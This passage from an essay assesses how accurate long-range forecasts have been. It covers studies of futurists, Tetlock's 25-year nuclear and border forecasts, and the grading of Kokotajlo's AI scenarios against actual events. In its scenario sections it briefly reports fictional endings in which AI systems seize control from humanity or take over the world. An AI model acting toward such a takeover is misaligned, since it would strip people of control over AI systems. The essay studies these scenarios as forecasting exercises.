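|---|---|---|
| Machine costs put a ceiling on wages | *The Age of Em*, Restrepo | Customers accept machine work, and companies can copy it. |
| Labour's share approaches zero | Restrepo, Trammell and Patel | Machines can do all essential work, and their number keeps growing. |
| Total wages end up higher than before automation | Restrepo | Land, energy and materials do not become scarce. |
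| Growth exceeds 20% a year before full automation | *GATE* | Investment is far higher than it was in 2025. |
| Wealth keeps concentrating | Trammell and Patel | Property rules last, and some owners save more or earn higher returns. |

The results in the first two rows have the most support, because they appear in models that differ in many other ways. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models all assume competitive markets, secure property, or both, and all assume that people can own AI systems that do as they are told. If one of these assumptions fails, several models could be wrong for the same reason.

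Economic theory therefore supports the income part of Freeman's claim fairly well, provided that machines can replace workers in all essential jobs and that the machines' owners keep control of them. It gives much less support to his claim that the owners will also rule, because none of the formal models includes a government that owners could influence or voters could remove.

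## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Freeman's claim that the owners of machines will rule is partly a political forecast, and economic models have not supplied the political part. But people have long made forecasts about politics, technology and daily life, and many of those forecasts can now be checked because their dates have passed. If they usually came true, there would be some reason to trust new forecasts about a society with AI, even without a theory of how that society would work.

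In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more have been, so that his employer, Open Philanthropy, could judge how far to rely on them when making grants. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much of value from the record.

Long-range forecasts can be hard to check, partly because their wording is vague. A 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, and it was about 10 parts per million too high. But a 1964 forecast was that by 2000, automation would have advanced from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A computer had beaten the world chess champion by then, but whether that makes the forecast true depends on what counts as a high-IQ machine.

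Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. If half of a forecaster's predictions came true, she was well calibrated if she gave each a 50% chance, but very overconfident if she gave each 90%. Most exercises also lacked a baseline, so readers cannot tell how hard the predictions were. A forecaster could get a perfect record by making only easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent studies went back to check them, so the forecasters faced little penalty for being wrong.

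### Counting the hits

Muehlhauser commissioned a study from Bryce Space and Technology, a consulting firm that had already checked old technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. The study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), examined 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as NASA, the United Nations and the Club of Rome. The firm's researchers extracted 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, and could establish the outcomes of 435 of them. About 35% of those 435 had come true on time.

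The rate was 41% for population, 37% for technology and only 18% for the economy. It also varied by method, from 48% for forecasts that extended numerical trends to 16% for those based on expert opinion. But all the expert-opinion forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so the low figure may reflect that report's faults. One of its forecasts was that soldiers would have a lightweight personal rocket weapon by 1984. The US Army had introduced the bazooka in 1942, so the researchers suspected that they had misunderstood what the forecasters meant.

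Forecasts of more than twenty years succeeded about as often as forecasts of ten years (36% and 34%), partly because the researchers allowed longer forecasts a larger error. They counted a forecast as successful if its timing was right to within 30% of its length, which is three years for a ten-year forecast and nine for a thirty-year one. The similar success rates therefore suggest that errors in timing grew roughly in proportion to the length of the forecast.

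*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, included shorter-range forecasts and did find that they were more accurate. It also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, though the researchers could not explain why from their data. In both studies, forecasters were as likely to name a date that was too early as too late, so there is no general correction to apply to a forecast about AI.

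Mullins reports that every method she tested beat a random guess. Muehlhauser was not convinced by the comparison, and it is hard to see what a fair random guess would be. A coin toss is reasonable for an election between two parties, but there is no equally obvious probability that a given invention will appear between 1991 and 2009.

### *The Year 2000*

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. It listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each prediction on a five-point scale. About 45% had an average rating good enough to count as accurate.

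The predictions the panel rated best included pervasive business use of computers and cheap worldwide communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". Human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst. About 80% of the predictions in computing and communication were accurate, compared with at most 50% in each of the other eight fields.

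Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to trends that were already steady in 1967. Computers were becoming more capable and cheaper, and lower costs let more people experiment, which kept the trends going. This is encouraging for forecasting AI from the growth of computing power, but Albright explained the success afterwards, and only for one field in one book. Steady trends can also stop, as they did in aviation, where aircraft had been getting faster for decades by 1967 but airliners today are no faster than the jets of that time.

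Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concluded that they probably did mean that 90% to 95% of the predictions would come true, even though many are quite radical. He reasoned that their odds for a second list of "less likely" innovations correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the first list were more than 83% likely.

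If they gave each of the 100 predictions a 92% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score was

$$0.45 \times (0.92 - 1)^2 + 0.55 \times (0.92 - 0)^2 \approx 0.47$$

Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. So the list may have been full of interesting and often correct ideas and still have been worse than useless to a reader who took its probabilities literally. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky thinks this pattern recurs, with people often getting 40% to 50% of their interesting predictions right but looking foolish because they present them with great confidence.

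### Disputes over futurists' records

To test this on people who had not become famous for being right, Karnofsky worked with a firm called Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of science fiction. The researchers searched about a third of the writers' non-fiction, including essays and interviews, for predictions involving technology. Karnofsky then looked at the predictions made at least thirty years ahead. Excluding ambiguous cases, Clarke was right 47% of the time, Asimov 44% and Heinlein 32%.

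Asimov made some impressive correct predictions. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did much worse on difficult predictions (those that went beyond existing trends or were oddly detailed), getting one right and sixteen wrong.

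Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded from Arb's results that the three writers were neither great nor terrible at prediction. Karnofsky agreed, but argued that forecasts about transformative AI should do better, because the forecasters have spent thousands of hours on evidence and counterarguments while the novelists were mostly guessing. He thinks people should take AI forecasts seriously even if they are only as good as Asimov's.

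A critic replied that futurists have a poor record. Of the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, the critic found that all those whose predictions were clear enough to judge had done poorly. The physicist Michio Kaku was right about 3% of the time. The critic blamed a habit of applying one big idea, such as exponential growth, to every subject. People with deep knowledge of a particular industry, including some early leaders of Microsoft, did much better. But the critic had picked these forecasters from memory, and people tend to remember the ones who turned out to be right.

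The two sides mostly judged different people, but both considered Ray Kurzweil. His admirers give him a success rate of 86%, while the critic reviewed the list behind that figure and got 7%. Karnofsky cites two assessments that fall in between. Of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

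Graders can disagree even when nobody has a reputation to defend. Heinlein predicted that a giant radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this as correct, apparently because planes have autopilots. A reader objected that Heinlein had meant central control by a computer, and that no such system exists. Arb agreed to change the result to "ambiguous". Hines, a futurist who regraded Kahn and Wiener's 100 predictions, found that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close, so a generous grader could have given the same list nearly 75%.

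So a single success rate is weak evidence of whether people can foresee the distant future. Comparisons between subjects are more reliable if the same graders judged the forecasts on every subject by the same standards.

### Devices and the society around them

Arb's researchers separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from those about how it would interact with the economy or culture, so the two groups can be compared. Karnofsky gives figures for the first group and for all predictions together, and subtracting one from the other gives the figures for the second group.

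| | Correct predictions about technology alone | Correct predictions about its economic or cultural effects |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers were better at predicting devices than their effects. The samples are small, especially Asimov's, and the social predictions may have been more ambitious. Still, one would expect this difference if social effects depend on both the device and what people decide to do with it.

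The accuracy of one of Clarke's predictions depends on how it is interpreted. In 1964 he predicted that communications satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth, and that perhaps within fifty years someone could conduct business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. Karnofsky counts this as correct if Clarke was talking about business calls. If Clarke meant that where people worked would no longer matter, the prediction was much less successful, because companies still pay very high rents to be in London.

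But social forecasts are not always harder than technology forecasts. In Mullins's results, population forecasts did slightly better than technology forecasts, while economic forecasts did far worse. Anyone who would be over forty in 2000 was already alive in 1960, so forecasters could count a large part of the future population. Kahn and Wiener similarly argued that planners can usefully look much further ahead on matters like city planning than on international relations, because large trends are easier to project than sequences of unique events.

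The list of inventions was a minor part of their book. Most of it described possible societies and political situations, which they called "surprise-free" projections. They warned that such a projection might be the most likely of a thousand possibilities and still have less than a one in a hundred chance of happening. They were right to say so, but it means nobody can score the part of the book that most resembles a description of society after transformative AI, because differences between a projection and the actual world of 2000 don't show that they made an error.

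### Bombs and borders over 25 years

The best test of long-range social forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected probability estimates and checked them years later. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups considered 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries, and estimated how likely each was to declare that it had nuclear weapons, and to prove it with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

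Four of the forecasters in 1988 and eleven in 1997 were specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread. Nine of the 1997 group were specialists in borders and secession. The rest were well-educated people from other fields. By 2022, India, Pakistan and North Korea had declared themselves nuclear powers, and nine of the 40 border questions had ended in a change.

The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The baseline is a forecaster who always uses the actual frequency of change over the relevant period as the predicted probability. Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so this baseline is harder to beat than it looks.

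| Subject and years ahead | Specialists | Other forecasters | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Over all three periods, the nuclear specialists averaged a score of 0.034 and the non-specialists 0.057. For 25-year forecasts, the specialists' score was half the baseline's. The specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-specialists. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, the specialists were wrong 23% of the time and the non-specialists 45%, so the specialists were not simply exaggerating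 the danger.

Expertise made no meaningful difference to forecasts about borders, where specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors grew 2.5 times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons. After 25 years, both groups were only slightly more accurate than the baseline.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear specialists had more knowledge to draw on, because the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the political conditions that lead borders to change. They think someone could reproduce most of the specialists' judgments by asking whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is threatened, and whether allies could reassure it or other countries could bribe or force it to stop. In 1997 one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear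 powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006.

This complicates the contrast between devices and society. Building a nuclear bomb is a political decision, yet specialists predicted well, 25 years ahead, which governments would do it. It seems to have helped that few governments were candidates, that the steps towards a weapon were known, and that a government could not take them quickly or in complete secrecy. Forecasts about which governments or companies will control the largest AI data centres might have some of these advantages. Forecasts about how voters will react to mass unemployment look much more like the border questions.

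The forecasters also made an error of reasoning that matters for any distant risk. If the chance of an event is *f* in each five-year period, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* such periods is

$$1 - (1-f)^T$$

Someone who gives an event a 10% chance within 5 years should therefore give it about 41% within 25 years, if the risk stays constant. Most people who started at 10% or higher raised their estimates for longer periods by less than a constant risk implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to the implied figures. Averaging several people's answers also improved accuracy, especially for the 25-year forecasts.

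### How far the 25-year results apply to AI

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their data can support little. The samples were tiny, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10%, which is too coarse for rare events, and 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers write that whatever predictability they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

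The choice of questions is the biggest obstacle to applying the results to AI. The researchers deliberately picked subjects in which change was rare, occurring in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. A forecaster could usually do well by expecting no change and picking out the few exceptions. If transformative AI arrives, many laws, jobs and alliances may change within a few years, and a habit of expecting little change would make forecasts much less accurate.

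The study includes an example of how one event could have reversed a good forecasting record. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, while the others said 13%. There was no nuclear war, so the specialists scored better. If one had occurred before 2007, the researchers calculate, the specialists would have had the worse score over the 10-year and 25-year questions, 0.85 against 0.73. Nobody can tell from a single run of history whether the specialists knew that the risk was low or were lucky. For the next hundred years, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%.

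To estimate how accuracy declines beyond 25 years, the researchers fitted a curve to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended it. On this curve, border forecasts become no better than always answering 50% shortly after 50 years, while the specialists' nuclear forecasts stay better than that for a century. But always answering 50% is a very low standard for events this rare, and the curve is based on only three time horizons.

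Sceptics can therefore say that expertise failed on questions about borders, while optimists can say that the results show some foresight over 25 years, which some sceptics had denied was possible. Tetlock and colleagues propose that the two sides design new tests together and state beforehand how much each possible result would change their minds. This is sensible, but a new 25-year test would probably finish too late to help anyone prepare for AI.

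### A tournament that included AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock works with, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included questions about AI. It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records on short-range questions about world events. Over several months, participants made forecasts on their own, discussed them in teams, and tried to persuade one another.

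Experts and superforecasters still disagreed at the end of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction caused by AI, at 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The two groups had read each other's arguments and had money at stake, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later looked for milestones that might change minds on either side.

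Nobody will be able to score those forecasts for decades, but the tournament also included questions with much nearer dates. In 2025 the institute checked those with known answers. Of the four about AI's progress, three covered standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened by 2025.

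| AI question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| General knowledge test | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. A 2.3% forecast for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible, and an 8.6% forecast gets 0.84. The groups were forecasting only three years ahead, in computing, the field where Kahn and Wiener's 33-year forecasts had been most accurate. Steady trends in computing power evidently do not make it easy to predict what AI systems will be able to do.

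Anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would get all four questions wrong, so the questions are not independent evidence. The results also do not show that the experts are right about extinction. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and how large they thought the long-term risks were. Someone can correctly expect rapid progress in mathematics and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of AI systems.

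On these questions, both the superforecasters and the experts predicted slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. This weakens a common argument for caution, that people excited about a technology always exaggerate its speed, although Kurzweil's predictions were mostly too early. A society that had planned around the superforecasters' dates would have had less time to prepare than it expected.

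### What experts expect AI to do to society

The institute has since started a longer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It regularly surveys more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI industry professionals, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Its questions cover society as well as technology and specify dates, so the forecasts should eventually provide some of the evidence that Muehlhauser could not find.

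In the first results, published in November 2025, the median expert expected AI to be about as influential by 2040 as electricity or the car. That matches the middle of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels, below changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The median expert also expected generative AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and 15% of adults to use AI daily for companionship or emotional support.

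Such medians don't show how unsure the panel was about the overall direction. The institute described three possible worlds for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but changes little. In the fast one, it outperforms any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks, and finds new cures by itself. The average expert predicted that in 2030, 28% of the panel would say the slow world was the closest match, 23% would choose the fast one, and about half would choose the one in between.

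The experts behind those numbers were predicting each other's later opinions. This lets the institute score a question about society as a whole that would otherwise be too vague to settle. But if the panel in 2030 misjudges its own time, the forecasters who share its mistake will get the best scores.

The panel's answers also vary so much that a planner would have to prepare for very different societies. In the slow world, most people keep their jobs and Freeman's question about who owns the machines matters little for now, but in the fast world that question could be urgent within a few years. Lifland and his colleagues think there is about a 50% chance of something even more extreme than the panel's fast world before 2028.

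## Written AI scenarios compared with events

Surveys and tournaments ask separate questions, and the answers may not be consistent with one another. A scenario writer tries to describe a single consistent future in which each event follows from earlier ones. Kokotajlo (2021) did this in *What 2026 looks like*, which he wrote while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, before he founded the AI Futures Project. He wrote a history of 2022, then treated it as if it had happened and wrote the most plausible 2023 he could think of, and continued year by year to 2026.

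He thought most storytellers choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events have no planned ending. Working forwards forces the writer to keep asking what people would do next. Sometimes the writer finds that an outcome is more plausible than it seemed, or can't find a believable way to reach it. A story with specific dates also gives people who argue about abstractions like "fast takeoff" something definite to disagree with.

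The method produces only one path, and a story so detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Kokotajlo often found a step implausible but kept it because he couldn't think of a better one. He expected events to diverge from his story quickly, and asked anyone who held this against him to show an equally detailed story they had written in 2021 that proved more accurate.

Governments tend to prefer a set of scenarios to a single one. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) compares several possible worlds on six scales, including AI capability, job displacement and international cooperation. In one, the economy grows substantially, but many people lose their jobs and developers neglect safety because they are racing each other. A set like this prepares planners for more possibilities than a single scenario would, but it is harder to learn from afterwards, because one scenario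 in a wide enough set will resemble whatever happens.

### Nearcasting

In 2022 Karnofsky proposed "nearcasting", which avoids forecasting most of the developments that lead to transformative AI. A nearcaster assumes that transformative AI arrives in a world much like the present one and asks what people should do about it. The name comes from "nowcasts", which estimate who would win an election if it were held today. In Karnofsky's main example, a company called Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. It could delay for 6 to 24 months to make its systems safer without a less careful competitor building such AI first. In this scenario, developers still train AI largely by trial and error, and AI has not yet transformed the economy.

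Nearcasting saves the forecaster from guessing a decade of elections, products and laws. It also doesn't require detailed predictions of AI's early commercial uses, which Karnofsky thought were in some ways harder to predict than its long-run consequences. If transformative AI comes soon, the nearcast's assumptions will be close to the truth, and those are also the cases in which people have least time to think. Analysts can repeat the exercise every few years and see which of their conclusions change. Karnofsky didn't think this was a good way to learn from experience, but he thought the subject offered few better ones.

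Nearcasting leaves out whatever weaker AI systems might change first. Karnofsky pointed out that his assumptions imply a fast takeoff, and he considered this one of the main ways reality would probably differ from his example. If takeoff is slow, millions of people in the company's country may already have lost their jobs to AI, and voted accordingly, by the time the company makes its decision. Nearcasting is therefore a sensible way to plan an AI company's last months before transformative AI, but a poor way to predict the society around it. A nearcast also gives no dates for events, so nobody can score it as they can score Kokotajlo's story.

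### *What 2026 looks like*

In Kokotajlo's scenario, companies turn language models into chatbots in 2022, and these are fun but erratic. In 2023 excitement about AI is intense, and the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train but earn the money back within about a year. In 2024 models stop getting much bigger, the excitement fades, and the United States and China fight over computer chips. Governments and political campaigns use AI for propaganda. In 2025 developers get better results by letting AI systems work for longer before answering, and AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. By 2026 AI assistants are finally doing useful work and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, but economic growth has not sped up. The internet has split into territories belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist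 Party and Putin, each with its own censorship and propaganda.

Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story to "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", but the published version ends with 2026, just before it would have described society after transformative AI. In a later comment he explained that AI systems take over the world in his unfinished draft of 2027, and that he had found takeover difficult and confusing to write about. When the AI Futures Project announced its next scenario in 2025, he wrote that he had "chickened out". He also thought many readers who expected transformative AI to take twenty years or more had found his account of 2026 believable without noticing how close it was to a takeover.

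*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, a reader's assessment from February 2025, breaks the story's account of the years that had passed into 35 claims and grades them with the scheme Arb had used for predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein.

| Year described | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
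| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

Excluding unclear cases, as Karnofsky did for the science fiction writers, Kokotajlo was right 73% of the time, compared with 47% for Clarke. But Clarke was predicting at least thirty years ahead and Kokotajlo at most about three, and Kokotajlo's share of correct claims had already fallen by almost half by the third year. The grades for Kokotajlo's claims are also rough, because the grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Some of the claims, such as "the hype is building", are very vague.

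The grader had the impression that Kokotajlo did better on technology than on society. The rest of the story can now be checked too. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through it year by year with Kokotajlo.

| | What Kokotajlo expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **AI and the AI industry** | AI systems reason by writing notes to themselves | They do, and developers call it chain of thought |
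| | Useful AI assistants by 2026 | They arrived on time |
| | Expert-level Diplomacy in 2025 | It came in 2022, though only against people who did not know they were playing an AI |
| | New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | The factories were late and the shortage got worse |
| **Politics, work and culture** | A US–China fight over chips in 2024 | The US restricted exports in late 2022 |
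| | AI propaganda reshapes politics | It had far less visible effect than he feared |
| | The internet splits into separate political territories | It mostly did not |
| | Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots by 2026 | More than a billion do |

Kokotajlo attributed his correct predictions about technology to repeatedly asking what the obvious next step was. For example, if a model can predict text, developers will train it to hold a conversation, then to write out its reasoning, then to work with other copies of itself. He thought he had been lucky with the exact years. He was also right about some outcomes for the wrong reasons. For example, he expected developers to make assistants by training language models on games, but they used problems in mathematics, programming and web research.

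Kokotajlo's method of extending trends failed in politics. In 2021, many technology companies seemed to him to be siding with the left in deciding what users could post, and he assumed this would continue. Then Elon Musk bought Twitter, and some companies moved towards Donald Trump while others tried to look neutral. None of these changes followed from developments in AI. Kokotajlo also referred in passing to "Harris' election" in 2024, which Kamala Harris lost. He accepts that he was probably wrong about propaganda too, but he isn't certain, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

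The graders disagree even about technology. The 2025 grader considered the claim that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024 one of the most impressive in the story, but Collier pointed out that some companies did train bigger ones.

A hit rate also doesn't measure whether writing a scenario raised new questions, which was part of the exercise's purpose. When Kokotajlo reached 2026 in his scenario, he had to decide how chatbots would talk about themselves once millions of people were asking them whether they had feelings. He guessed that companies would start with flat denials and that users would find these boring, which he now considers partly right. He says he only thought of the question because the story had reached that point, and a forecaster answering someone else's list of questions would probably never have encountered it.

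### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario that continues past the point where Kokotajlo had stopped. They again wrote it one period at a time, and when they reached the end they discarded the draft and started over. The scenario follows an invented company, OpenBrain. In 2025 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, are impressive but unreliable. In early 2026 they automate much of programming, and in mid-2026 the Chinese government combines the country's AI projects. During 2027 AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent. The story then splits into an ending in which developers keep racing and AI systems seize control from humanity, and a more hopeful one in which developers slow down.

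The title of "AI 2027" misled some readers. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year for human-level AI to arrive, but most of them had later median estimates. They added a note explaining this in November 2025.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports how the group scored its own scenario in February 2026. For each measurable claim, the group compared the actual pace of change with the scenario's pace. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix problems in real software, the best score was 72% at the start. The group had expected 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the expected pace. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Averaging across categories, the group concluded that the world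 was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

A pace can be turned into a new forecast. In the scenario, takeoff begins around January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace it would begin after

$$\frac{21}{0.65} \approx 32 \text{ months}$$

which is December 2027. The calculation assumes that everything slows down by the same factor. That is a reasonable guess for things that depend on each other, such as computing power and coding ability. It makes little sense for political events, because a government that has decided against a policy is not carrying it out at 65% speed.

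The table sorts the main claims by what had happened to them by August 2026, when Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again.

| Outcome | Claims in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| Roughly on time | Personal assistants that few people use; coding agents that need little supervision; automation of coding in early 2026; Chinese models about six months behind American ones |
| Late | 85% on SWE-bench Verified; a $500 billion valuation for the leading company, four months late |
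| Had not happened | The Chinese government unites its country's AI projects; leading American companies can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees; AI becomes much more prominent in the public's mind, by the survey measure the group had chosen |
| Cannot yet be judged | AI takes over all of AI research and becomes superintelligent; both endings |

Outside checks gave broadly similar results. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that the best system on a test of computer use came within three points of the score forecast for August 2025, about a month late. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes agents booming in research and programming while consumers mostly ignored AI web browsers and shopping tools, as the scenario had forecast. In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* listed 27 of the 53 predictions it follows as confirmed, ahead or on track, and only 4 as behind. But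 another 13 were listed as "emerging", a vague label, and 9 could not yet be tested.

The group's scenario also deserved little credit for describing companies giving their models a written set of rules. Companies were already doing this, and the group admitted that it was an easy prediction. The group expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real gap was two months at most. This error matters more than a test score arriving later than predicted, because how much power one company can gain from a takeoff depends heavily on its lead.

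### A score that keeps moving

By August 2026 the estimated pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise reflected real events. In a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers noted that valuations, which the group had put at 44% of the expected pace in February, were now roughly on trend. But Lifland and colleagues had also dropped the old test scores and the 2025 claims about computing power from the calculation. The test scores included the SWE-bench result, one of the scenario's worst misses. The computing power claims had mostly been on pace, so dropping them probably didn't raise the estimate. The new range isn't directly comparable with the old 65%, because it averages different things.

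Other choices made the score look worse. The AI Futures Project explained that, after a METR experiment in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, it lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up AI research in early 2025. AI then had to improve a lot just to reach the level at which the scenario began. Progress on this measure therefore counted as behind the scenario, even though AI had clearly become more useful to researchers during the year.

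The result of such a comparison can depend on details such as an error in a graph. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 66% of the pace shown in the graph that accompanied the scenario. But the graph was wrong, and growth was at 104% of the pace predicted by the group's underlying model. The group calculated both figures by comparing the same measurements with its April 2025 expectations. The higher figure is probably the better measure of the model's accuracy, but the lower one applies to anyone who relied on what the group published in 2025.

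In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate for Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI progress by as much as *AI 2027* had projected for five months later. The same month, Naam argued that the length of tasks AI can do in OpenAI's own work had grown much more slowly since June than in the scenario. Both could be correct if AI helps researchers a great deal but can't finish long, messy jobs alone, so whether the world is ahead of *AI 2027* depends on what is measured.

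Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were the main exception, being slightly too optimistic. The scenario *AI 2027* was also somewhat too fast on most of its measures, but its error was smaller than that of the forecasters usually considered more careful, and in a less common direction. Forecasters could also err in both directions. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, participants expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the result was 81%, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

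### Plan A and the 2030s

None of these gradings covers society after takeoff. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes such a society in detail, though the group calls its scenario, Plan A, a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries develop AI gradually and governments can check that they are complying.

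Life in this slowdown would still change extremely fast. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes economic growth reaching about 85% a year in 2032–33. Governments limit growth to one doubling a year by capping and trading computing power. In the mid-2030s they pause AI at roughly the level of top human experts. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and everyone receives a citizens' dividend paid for by the growth.

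A footnote in the scenario puts the growth of world output over the 2030s at about 200-fold. That works out at

$$200^{1/10} - 1 \approx 0.70$$

or 70% a year for ten years. The footnote has the real wealth of the average person growing by the same factor, partly because of the dividend. If the population barely changes, the arithmetic average would grow by about that much no matter who owned the wealth. A typical person would share in it only if governments paid the dividend and kept paying it after they had stopped needing most people's work. The growth comes from an economic model, but the dividend is a political assumption, and it supplies the answer to Freeman's question about what happens to people who own no machines. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement made a related complaint, asking the group at least to list its political assumptions.

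These forecasts are conditional, so nobody can check them unless governments make the agreement. The group gives only a 5% to 20% chance that something like Plan A will happen. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments follow the plan. The forecasts can still help people decide whether to support such an agreement, because they imply that slowing AI down would not by itself save most jobs.

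### How far an early success reaches

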